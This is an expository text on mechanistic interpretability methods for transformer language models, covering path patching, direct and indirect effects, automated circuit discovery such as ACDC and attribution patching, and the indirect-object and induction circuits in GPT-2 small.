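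The search takes longer when researchers also look for the heads that feed the first ones they found, because they have to repeat it for each new receiver. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) shortens the whole search by first discarding heads that a faster-to-compute score marks as unimportant. This cut the running time by 60% to 93% in models from GPT-2 small to one with 7 billion parameters, but it missed some heads. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the shortened search found 86% of the heads that the full search had found.

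### When path effects stop adding up

In the two-head example, the effect of A's direct path (1) and the effect of its path through B (4) add up to its total effect (5). To see why, give each path its own copy of $a$:

$$\Delta = 0.5a_{\text{direct}} + 2a_{\text{via B}}$$

Changing the first copy from 1 to −1 lowers $\Delta$ by 1, and changing the second lowers it by 4, whatever the value of the other copy. Activation patching changes both copies, so it lowers $\Delta$ by 5.

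This stops working if the sum passes through a non-linear function. Suppose it goes through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$\Delta = \max(0,\; 0.5a_{\text{direct}} + 2a_{\text{via B}})$$

The clean value is still 2.5, but the corrupted value is now 0, so A's total effect is 2.5. Patching the direct path lowers $\Delta$ to 1.5, an effect of 1. Patching the path through B makes the sum −1.5, which the ReLU turns into 0, an effect of 2.5. The two path effects now add up to 3.5, more than the total effect.

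A researcher can make the parts add up by leaving the first path patched while patching the second, but the split then depends on the order, and nothing about the network makes one order correct. Patching the direct path first attributes 1 to it and 1.5 to the path through B. Patching the path through B first attributes all 2.5 to it and nothing to the direct path.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first published in 2001, proved a general version of this result. If TE, DE and IE are the total, direct and indirect effects of changing $x$ to $x'$, then

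$$\text{TE}_{x\to x'} = \text{IE}_{x\to x'} - \text{DE}_{x'\to x}$$

The last term is the direct effect of the reverse change. In a linear system, reversing a change reverses the sign of its effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. In the ReLU example, the change from clean to corrupted has an indirect effect of −2.5. The reverse change has a direct effect of 0, because raising $a_{\text{direct}}$ from −1 to 1 while B stays corrupted still leaves the sum below zero. The formula therefore correctly gives a total effect of −2.5.

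A transformer has non-linear steps in its attention weights, MLPs and normalisation, so the effects of a head's separate paths may not add up to its total effect. But when Vig and colleagues changed words like *nurse* to *man* in prompts for GPT-2, the total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which they found surprising in a non-linear model. That result concerns gendered pronouns, so a study of agreement would need to check it again, for example by comparing a head's total effect from activation patching with the sum of its path effects.

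### Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

Pearl's terms apply to path patching if we treat the change in the sender's output as the drug and the later heads as the aspirin. Activation patching then measures the sender's total effect, path patching to the output measures its direct effect, and patching A through B measures an indirect effect.

Pearl distinguishes two kinds of direct effect, using the example of a drug given to patients who may also take aspirin. The controlled direct effect is the drug's effect when the experimenter sets the aspirin dose. The natural direct effect is the drug's effect when each patient takes the dose they would take without the drug. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero for this patient, because they would take no aspirin without the drug.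 The controlled direct effect is not zero if the experimenter sets a positive dose.

Freezing the later heads at their clean values gives a natural direct effect, while freezing them at zero gives a controlled direct effect, and the two can differ. In the ReLU example, A's direct effect is 1 when B stays at its clean value of 2. When B is set to 0, the effect is 0.5, because changing $a$ from 1 to −1 lowers $\Delta$ from 0.5 to 0.

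Indirect effects are harder to isolate, because holding other variables fixed can't block a direct connection between a cause and its outcome. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give the patient the dose of aspirin they would have taken with it. Similarly, when A is patched through B, the output receives A's clean value directly, along with the value B would have had if A were corrupted.

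A path-specific effect extends this to any chosen set of connections, which carry the changed value while all the others carry the values they would have had without the change. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that their general form of path patching, which can test a hypothesis about many paths at once, is a deterministic version of this quantity. Pearl also shows that some path-specific effects cannot be calculated from data on patients, even in simple models with no hidden common causes. This isn't a problem for a neural network, because a researcher can run it with any combination of clean and corrupted values.

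### Choices that change the answer

Two studies can both measure a head's "direct effect on the logits" and still get different numbers, because they hold different things fixed.

Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute, so the direct effect they measure includes routes through the MLPs. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) also lets the MLPs recompute. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has three MLPs after it, in layers 9, 10 and 11. Its output can pass through any combination of these, so the "direct path" includes $2^3=8$ routes. For a head in layer 0, it includes 4,096. Freezing the MLPs too would leave only the route straight along the residual stream.

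Whether we freeze or recompute the MLPs can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the two-head model also has an MLP that reads A and adds another $a$ to the logit difference. A's direct effect is still 1 if we freeze the MLP, but 3 if we recompute it. MLPs can matter this much in real models too. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the name task well when they knocked out any one MLP after the first layer, but failed when they knocked out all of them.

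Recomputing also has a weakness, because in step 3 the MLPs receive a corrupted signal from the sender alongside clean signals from every other head, a mixture that neither prompt produces. If an MLP responds unusually to this mixture, the measured effect includes that response.

Researchers may also freeze only part of each later head. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes how freezing the attention weights separates paths through those weights from paths through the values. This blocks fewer paths than freezing the head's whole output. If B gets $a$ through its values, freezing only its attention weights still lets the change pass through B, so patching A has an effect of 5, compared with 1 when B's whole output is frozen.

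The final normalisation step divides the residual stream by a scale that depends on its length. Changing one head changes this scale, which affects every other component's contribution to the logits. Rushing and Nanda give a formula for a head that affects nothing else on the way to the output:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after the change, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own contribution, calculated with the old scale. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's contribution falls by 0.5, and the residual stream becomes slightly shorter, so that $S/S'=1.02$. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. With the scale frozen, it would fall by 0.5.

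The same formula works for a logit difference, where the distortion is usually smaller because much of the normalisation effect raises or lowers both logits together and so cancels. If the logit for *are* is 2.5 higher than the logit for *is*, the first term is only +0.05, and the difference falls by 0.46.

Rushing and Nanda measured this effect in head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, which they picked as a clear example. Pythia's attention heads and MLPs run in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. On the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most, replacing its output with one from unrelated text shortened the residual stream in 91% of cases, and setting it to zero did so in all of them. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair across their experiments.

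Recomputing the normalisation scale shows what the model would do after the change, while freezing it isolates what the head adds. Either is reasonable, but a study should report which it used.

Token position matters much less for path patching to the logits than for activation patching. Only attention heads move information between positions. If all the other heads are frozen, a change at *keys* cannot reach the last word of "The keys to the cabinet", where the model predicts the verb. Patching the sender at every position therefore has the same effect as patching it only at the last position.

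A head can be essential for agreement and still have a direct effect of exactly zero on the logits. In *The keys to the cabinet*, an early head might mark *keys* as the subject, and a later head might carry its number to *cabinet*. Patching the direct path from each head to the logits can find the later head but not the early one.

Activation patching can find different kinds of heads, and the choice of position helps to tell them apart. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) applied the method to logic problems, in models with 4 billion parameters or more. Patching at the words that differed between the prompts located heads that read the relevant facts. Patching at the token just before the answer located heads involved in the decision, and these were generally in later layers.

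### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution is a faster way to estimate a head's direct effect. It uses the dot product introduced earlier, with the normalisation scale saved from the original run, to calculate the head's contribution to the gap between the *are* and *is* logits. It takes only one run of the model for all 144 heads.

In the two-head example, A contributes 0.5 and B contributes 2 to the logit difference of 2.5 on the clean prompt. The path patching effects, 1 and 4, are twice as large because patching replaces each clean contribution with its opposite instead of removing it. For example, A's contribution goes from 0.5 to −0.5, a change of 1.

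The two methods differ more seriously on constant contributions. A head that adds 3 logits to *are* after every subject gets an attribution of 3, but its path patching effect is 0 because its output is the same on both prompts. The 0 is more useful for finding heads that carry the subject's number. Subtracting the attribution on the corrupted prompt from the attribution on the clean prompt removes the constant contribution. If the scale is the same for both prompts, the result exactly matches path patching with the MLPs and normalisation frozen.

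With those parts free to recompute, attribution is only an approximation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error caused by the final normalisation alone. They defined a head's direct effect as the change in the logits when they subtract its output $c$ from the final residual stream $r$ and normalise again:

$$\text{DE}(c)=\text{LN}(r)\,W_U-\text{LN}(r-c)\,W_U$$

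Here LN is the normalisation and $W_U$ is the unembedding. Across the heads of GPT-2 small, attribution differed from this direct effect by an average of 49% of the effect's size. In a copy of the model fine-tuned to work without normalisation, this error fell to zero. A copy fine-tuned with its normalisation intact had an error of 58%, so the extra training did not cause the drop.

The error should be smaller in a typical agreement experiment, which swaps head outputs between similar prompts and measures a logit difference. Baroni and colleagues removed each head's output completely and measured the logit of a single token, and both choices make normalisation matter more.

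*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compares the two methods more directly. Its task is to complete prompts like "The war lasted from 1873 to 18" with a later year. For the three most important neurons in one MLP, projecting their outputs onto the vocabulary gave nearly the same pattern as patching their direct paths to the logits, though the sizes differed. Attribution is therefore good for making a first list of candidate heads, but path patching is better for measuring how much each one matters, particularly if some of its effect goes through later MLPs.

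### When "path patching" means something else

Some papers use the name "path patching" for ordinary activation patching. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) defines path patching as replacing a component's activation with one from another prompt and measuring the change in the output. The definition does not mention a receiver or freezing other heads, and Africa attributes the main map of head effects to activation patching, so the scores are best read as total effects.

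*HydraHead* (2026) incorrectly describes activation patching as measuring each component's direct effect, with all other components held at their clean values. That is path patching to the output. In ordinary activation patching, later components recompute their outputs after the patch.

Readers can tell whether a study measured a direct or a total effect by checking how it treats the heads after the patched one. If the method holds them at their clean values, it measures a direct effect. If they recompute, or the paper doesn't mention them, it probably measures a total effect. The code is often clearer than the text, because path patching has to overwrite every later head, while activation patching overwrites only one. The number of runs doesn't distinguish the two methods, since both need 146 for GPT-2 small.

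*A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026), a study of how models choose between pronouns like *her* and *them*, describes path patching in two inconsistent ways. In the main description, the researcher restores all "downstream" components to their original values, which isolates a direct effect. The step-by-step list has "upstream" instead. Upstream components come before the patch and already have their clean values, so restoring them would do nothing, and the experiment would be activation patching.

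Nguyen and colleagues avoid this confusion by calling their method "total-effect path patching". They corrupt a sender without freezing the heads between it and a later head, record how the later head's output changes, and insert only that changed output into a new clean run. They warn that the result does not show direct communication between the two heads. In the two-head example, their method would correctly give 4 for A through B. It would also give 4 if A had no direct connection to B and a third head carried the signal between them.

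The results can also show which method a study used. If patching a head only at *keys* changes the verb after "The keys to the cabinet", the later heads must have been recomputed rather than frozen. For heads in the last layer, both methods give the same result because there are no later heads to freeze. Head 11.7, which has the largest effect in Africa, is in the last layer of GPT-2 small, so its total effect is also its direct effect in the sense that Wang and colleagues use.

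## Tracing back to the heads that feed the first ones found

A researcher can find the earlier heads that path patching to the logits misses by repeating the experiment with a later head as the receiver instead of the logits. The heads found this way become the next receivers, and the search continues back towards the input.

### Patching into a query, key or value

A head computes a query, keys and values, so the researcher has to choose which of these receives the change. As before, the researcher first saves every head's output on both prompts. For the effect of one sender through one receiver's query, the remaining steps are:

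1. Run the clean prompt again with the sender at its corrupted output and every other head at its clean output. Record the query that the receiver computes, but keep the receiver's own output at its clean value.
2. Run the clean prompt once more with no changes except that the recorded query overwrites the receiver's query. Recompute everything after the receiver, including later heads.
3. Calculate the new logit difference. The change from the unpatched clean run is the sender's effect through that query.

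Step 1 gives the query that the receiver would have if only the sender and any MLPs between the two had changed. Step 2 restores the sender's clean output, so the sender can affect the answer only through the receiver's query. The heads after the receiver recompute their outputs because the receiver may affect the answer through them.

Each sender now takes two runs instead of one. If the receivers are in layers 9 and 10 of GPT-2 small, the possible senders are the 120 heads in layers 0 to 9, and the search takes 242 runs per prompt pair.

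The three inputs have different meanings. Suppose a head at *cabinet* gives 0.9 of its attention to *keys* and 0.1 to *cabinet*, and copies +1 from a plural noun and −1 from a singular one, so its output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

| Input patched | Where the sender writes | What changes | Example | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | At *cabinet*, where the receiver also writes | Where the receiver attends | Attention splits evenly between the nouns | 0 |
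| Key | At a word the receiver could attend to | Where the receiver attends | *Keys* stops standing out, and attention splits evenly | 0 |
| Value | At a word the receiver attends to | What the receiver copies | *Keys* now counts as singular | −1 |

The sender has to write at the right word because step 1 freezes every head that could move the change to another word.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines which of these effects can show up. In "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", the subject is in the same position, so a head that marks that position would write nearly the same vector on both prompts. Patching that head's output into a query or key would change almost nothing, and the search would find mainly the heads that supply the noun's number through values. Finding the heads that direct attention requires a pair of prompts with the subject in different positions.

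### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues developed this backward search on the *John* and *Mary* task. They call the task indirect object identification because the missing name in "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" is the indirect object of *gave*. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random single-token names. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong name, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases.

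Their corrupted prompts keep the template but use three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the office, Kate gave a book to". No name appears twice, so nothing singles out one answer. This changes more than swapping *John* and *Mary* does. After a swap, one name still appears twice, so a head that only signals that some name was repeated would produce the same output on both prompts. Using three unrelated names removes that signal too.

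Patching to the logits had identified 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as the heads that write the right name. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, passed it through a head's value and output matrices and then the unembedding, and looked for that name among the five highest-scoring tokens. The name was among them more than 95% of the time for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

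To find what makes these name movers select *Mary*, Wang and colleagues next patched only into the heads' queries. They left out the values because the heads seem to copy whatever they attend to. They left out the keys because, they reasoned, *Mary* comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task. That is a good argument for *Mary*, since a word's vectors cannot depend on later words, but it does not cover the second *John*, whose key could mark the name as a repeat.

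Four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) had a large effect through the name movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first *John* and less to *Mary*. They called the four heads "S-inhibition heads" because, on clean prompts, these heads steer attention away from the subject, *John*.

The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second *John*, and they could be passing on the name itself or the place where it first appeared. To separate these, Wang and colleagues switched to activation patching and replaced the four heads' whole outputs with outputs from specially built sentences. Reversing only the position information lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing only the name information lowered it to 1.77, so both matter but position matters more. The position information seems to be relative, because adding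 text before the sentence made no difference.

The four heads do not attend to the first *John*, so they must get its position from heads that write at the second *John*. Path patching into their values found four such heads. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second *John* to the first. Wang and colleagues call these duplicate-token heads.

The other two heads, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the word just after the first *John*, as induction heads do. In a text with the pattern A B … A, an induction head attends from the second A to B and usually makes B more likely to come next. It can find B only if an earlier head has recorded at B's position that the previous word was A. Wang and colleagues therefore patched into the induction heads' keys at the word after the first *John*, and found 2.2 and 4.11, which attend mainly to the previous word. In this task, the induction heads' output gives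 the S-inhibition heads the position of the first *John* rather than serving to predict B.

Patching into the S-inhibition heads' keys also identified heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 push the model towards the right answer through the S-inhibition heads' values but away from it through their keys. A single score for each head would show only the net effect, so the inputs need separate tests.

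| Group | Heads | Receiver that revealed them |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Logits |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Logits |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Queries of the name movers |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | Values of the S-inhibition heads (keys for 0.10) |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | Values of the S-inhibition heads (keys for 5.8 and 5.9) |
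| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Keys of the induction heads |
| Backup name movers | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Logits, after removing the name movers |

This makes 26 heads out of 144, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Wang and colleagues directly tested the claim that position information starts with the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing these heads' outputs with ones carrying the wrong position did at least 88% as much damage as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the repeated name did less than 8% as much. They did not work out how the duplicate-token heads detect a match, and they did not search the MLPs.

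### The same circuit in GPT-2 Medium

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* repeated the search in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads, and found every type of head that Wang and colleagues had described. The heads that lower the score of the name they attend to differed between the models. In GPT-2 small they attend to all the names, while GPT-2 Medium has one such head, 19.1, which attends only to the second mention of the subject. It therefore lowers the score of the wrong name, and it had the largest direct effect of any head.

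The same paper traced a second task, in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and names the colour of one of them. When the top 2% of heads were taken at each step, 25 of 32 (78%) were the same in both tasks. The S-inhibition heads were also active on the colour task, but did not help. Intervening to make those heads and head 19.1 behave as they do in the name task raised accuracy on the colour task from 49.6% to 93.7%. So a head that patching finds on agreement prompts may not be specific to agreement, or even to grammar.

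### Adding heads and pruning edges

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a researcher's judgement at every step, but several methods automate the search. Greedy addition, a simple one, starts with every head corrupted, restores the head that most improves the logit difference, and repeats this with the remaining heads. Reaching 26 heads in GPT-2 small takes 144 + 143 + … + 119 = 3,419 runs per prompt pair.

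Greedy addition has trouble with chains because each head appears useless until the others are restored. If a name mover recomputes from its inputs while the S-inhibition heads are still corrupted, nothing directs it towards *Mary*, so restoring it may achieve little. Restoring an S-inhibition head also achieves little while the name movers are missing.

Pruning avoids this by starting from the complete model. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that prunes edges, which are connections from one component's output to one input of a later component. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and 31,320 of them lead into a head's query, key or value. MLPs count as components, so an edge between two heads leaves out the routes through MLPs that Wang and colleagues allowed. Recent usage has moved towards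 this narrower version, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines path patching as replacing the activation along a single edge.

ACDC starts at the logits and works back towards the input. At each component, it tests the incoming edges one at a time by feeds of the corrupted value through the edge, and measures how much further the output distribution moves from the original model's, using KL divergence. If the increase is below a threshold $\tau$, the algorithm permanently deletes the edge. Otherwise it keeps the edge and later examines the edges leading into the component it comes from. On the task of completing the dates of a war with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These edges covered all five types of component in the known circuit.

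Because deletions are permanent, the order of testing can matter. If either of two heads is enough to supply the subject's number, ACDC deletes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues found one case where the order changed their results.

ACDC also tends to miss heads that work against the right answer. With logit difference as the metric, deleting such a head looks like an improvement, and the searches on the name task never recovered the negative name movers. With KL divergence, they appeared only at very small thresholds, which also kept many other edges. Conmy and colleagues report that results also depended heavily on the metric and the corrupted prompts. On two tiny transformers that implement known programs, ACDC did badly with corrupted prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros.

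*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) replaces the edge-by-edge search with optimisation. Each edge gets a mixing weight that sets its value between clean and corrupted, and gradient descent adjusts all these weights at once to preserve the model's behaviour with as few edges as possible. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the resulting circuits in GPT-2 reproduced the model's behaviour as well as ACDC's did, with less than half as many edges. However, the method finds a set of edges that work together without measuring the effect of each one.

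### Estimating effects from gradients

Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, avoids running the model separately for each patch. It uses the gradient, the slope of the metric with respect to each number inside the model. For a sender $u$ and a receiver's input $v$, the estimated effect of feeding the corrupted value through the edge is

$$\widehat{\Delta M}_{u\to v}=(z_u^{\text{corrupted}}-z_u^{\text{clean}})\cdot\nabla_v M$$

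Here $z_u$ is the sender's output, $M$ is the metric, such as the logit difference, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of $M$ at $v$ in the clean run. The formula multiplies the change in the sender's output by this gradient. One clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients) are enough to estimate all 32,491 edges. Nanda calculates that the method is about 30,000 times faster than activation patching when applied to every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

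The price is an assumption that the slope stays constant all the way from the clean value to the corrupted one. The two-head example with a ReLU shows what happens when it does not:

$$\Delta=\max(0,\;0.5a_{\text{direct}}+2a_{\text{via B}})$$

Patching the path through B lowers $\Delta$ by 2.5. Attribution patching estimates a fall of 4, because the slope in the clean run is 2 and $a_{\text{via B}}$ changes by −2. Starting from the corrupted run, it misses the effect entirely. The slope there is zero, so it estimates that restoring B's clean value would have no effect, but this would raise $\Delta$ from 0 to 1.5.

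KL divergence causes the same problem in every model. It measures distance from the clean output, so it is at its minimum in the clean run and all its gradients there are zero. Attribution patching therefore needs a different metric, such as logit difference.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to edges and kept those with the largest estimated effects, positive or negative. On two of three tasks, the resulting circuits were closer than ACDC's to those people had found by hand. But in a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and were on average about twice as large as the true effects. The likely reason the method still works, given in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, is that choosing a circuit only requires putting the edges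 in roughly the right order. Syed and colleagues recommend using the estimates to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which did better than using the estimates alone.

### A head that attribution patching misses

Attribution patching sometimes also ranks heads in the wrong order. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared it with activation patching of whole heads on the name task in GPT-2 small. Head 4.11 had the seventh-largest true effect, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who followed up only the top 20 heads would have missed it.

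Zhang and Wang call 4.11 a duplicate-token head, but Wang and colleagues found that it attends to the previous word and influences the induction heads through their keys. This may help explain the error. Head 4.11 changes where the induction heads attend, and their output passes through the S-inhibition heads, which change where the name movers attend. Each change in attention goes through a softmax, so the slope can vary a lot along the way. If this is right, attribution patching is least reliable for the early heads that a backward search is meant to find.

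Zhang and Wang's correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion. If $a$ is the head's output and $\delta$ is the change that patching makes to it, then

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)=\nabla M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\text{remainder}$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes. A second backward pass gives the new term without computing the whole matrix. For head 4.11, the correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The estimate was still only about half the true effect, but the top 20 heads now matched the true top 20 exactly, up from a 95% match.

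A large correction relative to the original estimate can also indicate that the estimate is unreliable. For head 4.11, the ratio is 0.230 / 0.174, or 1.32, far above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang suggest. In Pythia-410M, this threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were off by that much. The ratio is useful for deciding which heads to patch properly.

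The correction can increase the error when patching makes a large change. On the name task in Pythia-410M, it raised the average error for the five most important heads from 22% to 47% of the range of true effects. Dividing the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18%. In the ReLU example the correction would do nothing, because the slope is constant on either side of the bend, so the second derivative in the clean run is zero.

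### Averaging the slope

Another remedy is to average the slope at several points between the two prompts. This is called integrated gradients. In the ReLU example, moving $a_{\text{via B}}$ alone from 1 to −1 gives a slope of 2 for the first 62.5% of the way and 0 after that. The average slope is 1.25, and multiplying it by the change of −2 gives a fall of 2.5, which is exactly right.

Doing this separately for every edge would be slow. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, instead blend the embeddings of the two whole prompts, so that all the activations in the model change together. Their method, EAP-IG, needs only five blends to score all the edges, but the scores can differ from the effects of patching each path alone. If both copies of $a$ in the example move from 1 to −1 together, the ReLU's output reaches 0 halfway, and the estimated falls are 0.5 for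 the direct path and 2 for the path through B. These add up to the total effect of 2.5, whereas patching each path alone gives falls of 1 and 2.5.

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small, including subject-verb agreement. Its circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as those from plain attribution patching, although circuits built from true patching scores sometimes did so better than both. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because the gradient is zero at the original input but not at the blended inputs.

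Building a circuit from the highest-scoring edges can leave parts of it unconnected, such as an edge into a head that has no edge out. Hanna and colleagues got better circuits with a greedy search, and *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) looks for the smallest circuit that retains 80% of the model's performance.

How the circuit is built can matter as much as refining the scores. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight line between the prompts with a path chosen to avoid places where the gradient vanishes. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), EAP-GP did worse than EAP-IG on both tasks tested. Building the circuit with a greedy search that keeps it connected improved both methods on the name task.

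### Keeping track of word positions

ACDC and the gradient methods usually give an edge one score for the whole prompt. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out two problems. An edge that scores +100 at one word and −100 at another gets a total of zero and drops out of the circuit. An edge with small effects at many words can also outrank one with a large effect at a single word. In GPT-2 small on the name task, preventing the cancellation changed 17% of the top 1% of edges, while using a different sample of the data changed about 4%.

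The method scores each edge separately at each word and adds edges for information moving between words. For example, it recomputes a head's output with only the value at *keys* corrupted, then multiplies the change in that output by its gradient. On the year-completion task, the resulting circuits performed as well as ordinary ones while using orders of magnitude fewer edges.

Scores for individual words are hard to average if the prompts have different lengths. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that *war* in one prompt and *Black Plague* in another both count as the subject. An agreement experiment could include both "The keys to the cabinet" and "The keys to the old wooden cabinet" by using spans for the subject, the distractor and the words between them. However, the spans must come in the same order in every prompt, and the scores are still gradient estimates.

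### Searching over whole paths

Patching an edge can affect the output through many paths, because everything after the receiver recomputes. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) instead measures one complete path at a time, from the input embeddings to the logits. It changes the message from the first component to the second, calculates how the second component's output would differ, passes only that difference to the third, and so on. Components off the path keep their original values.

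There are too many paths to test them all, so the search works backwards from the logits and extends a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a longer path never matters more than the partial path it extends, which can be false when inputs cancel. If a head receives +5 from one earlier head and −4 from another, removing the combined signal changes little, and the search may stop before it finds the two large contributions.

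On the name task in GPT-2 small, the method recovered 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but only 47.6% of the edges. When the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, its circuits were among the best for that model on a public benchmark. On Qwen-2.5, which has more layers, they scored 0.35 on a measure of how well a circuit performs, compared with 1.63 for a version of EAP-IG. Brunello and colleagues think the search found too few edges for a model of that depth.

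### Searching without corrupted prompts

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use no corrupted prompt. They compute gradients with respect to the model's weights over several paraphrases of each prompt, keep the directions that the gradients share, and rank heads and MLPs by how much they contribute to those directions. On 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the rankings were about as good as those from attribution patching or better. The resulting circuit can't depend on the choice of corrupted prompt, because there isn't one. But for agreement, the contrast between *key* and *keys* ties a head to grammatical number, and without it a high rank could equally reflect the noun's meaning or the prediction that a verb comes next.

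## Testing whether the located heads suffice and whether any are missing

A patching search produces a ranked list of heads, and the researcher proposes those above a chosen cut-off as the circuit. This is still a hypothesis, because the scores come from changing one head or connection at a time in an otherwise intact model. They do not show whether the chosen heads could do the task without the rest, and they can miss a head that matters only when another is disabled. Testing the circuit requires changing many parts of the model at once.

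### Giving every path its own prompt

The general form of path patching tests claims of the form "these paths matter and the others don't". The difficulty is that paths share components, so corrupting a component for one path corrupts it for all of them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues solve this by rewriting the network as a tree. Wherever two later components read the same output, they copy everything that produced it, so that each reader has a copy of its own. For a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add to the running vector, the rewriting gives

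$$G(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3)=f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big)+f_0(x_1)+x_0$$

Each of the four paths from input to output now has its own copy of the prompt. To test the hypothesis that $f_1$ makes no use of what $f_0$ writes, the researcher feeds the corrupted prompt into $x_3$ and the clean prompt into the other three. If the hypothesis is right, the output stays the same.

The average unexplained effect (AUE) measures how far it moves. Let $G(x)$ be the ordinary output on the clean prompt $x$, and $G_H(x,x')$ the output when every path that the hypothesis $H$ calls unimportant receives the corrupted prompt $x'$. With $\delta$ as some measure of difference, such as the absolute change in a logit difference,

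$$\text{AUE}(H)=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x),\,G_H(x,x')\big)\big]$$

Dividing by the effect of corrupting everything (the average total effect, or ATE) gives the proportion explained:

$$\text{proportion explained}=1-\frac{\text{AUE}(H)}{\text{ATE}},\qquad \text{ATE}=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x),G(x')\big)\big]$$

In the earlier two-head example, the logit difference was 2.5 on the clean prompt and −2.5 on the corrupted one, a total effect of 5. To test the hypothesis that only the path through head B matters, we corrupt head A's direct path. This lowers the logit difference to 1.5, which leaves 1 of the 5 unexplained, so the hypothesis explains 80% of the effect. The hypothesis that only A's direct path matters explains 20%. A hypothesis scores below zero if corrupting the supposedly unimportant paths lowers the logit difference more than corrupting all of the paths does.

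The average unexplained effect (AUE) can hide rare failures. A circuit for agreement that reproduced the model perfectly on 95% of prompts and failed completely on the 5% with distractors could still explain about 95% of the effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using the maximum unexplained effect when rare failures matter.

### What a simple account of induction left out

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried the method on the induction heads of their two-layer attention-only model. In the standard account, described earlier, a previous-token head in the first layer lets an induction head in the second find the token to copy. Attention patterns suggested that head 0.0 was the previous-token head and that heads 1.5 and 1.6 were the induction heads.

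They ran the model on 100,000 passages of web text, took the corrupted input from other passages, and measured the absolute change in the model's loss on each token. On their scale, 0% means a hypothesis does no better than treating the two induction heads as irrelevant, and 100% means it reproduces the model's loss on every token.

| Paths counted as important | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The textbook account | 28.2% |
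| Also first-layer heads that attend to their own position | 48.6% |
| Also information from up to three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Also paths that let head 1.5 recognise tokens likely to repeat | 73.5% |

The textbook account did badly even though each part was reasonable on its own. Restricting only the values explained 64.1%, only the queries 48.7%, and only the keys 53.3%. The losses built up when all three restrictions were combined.

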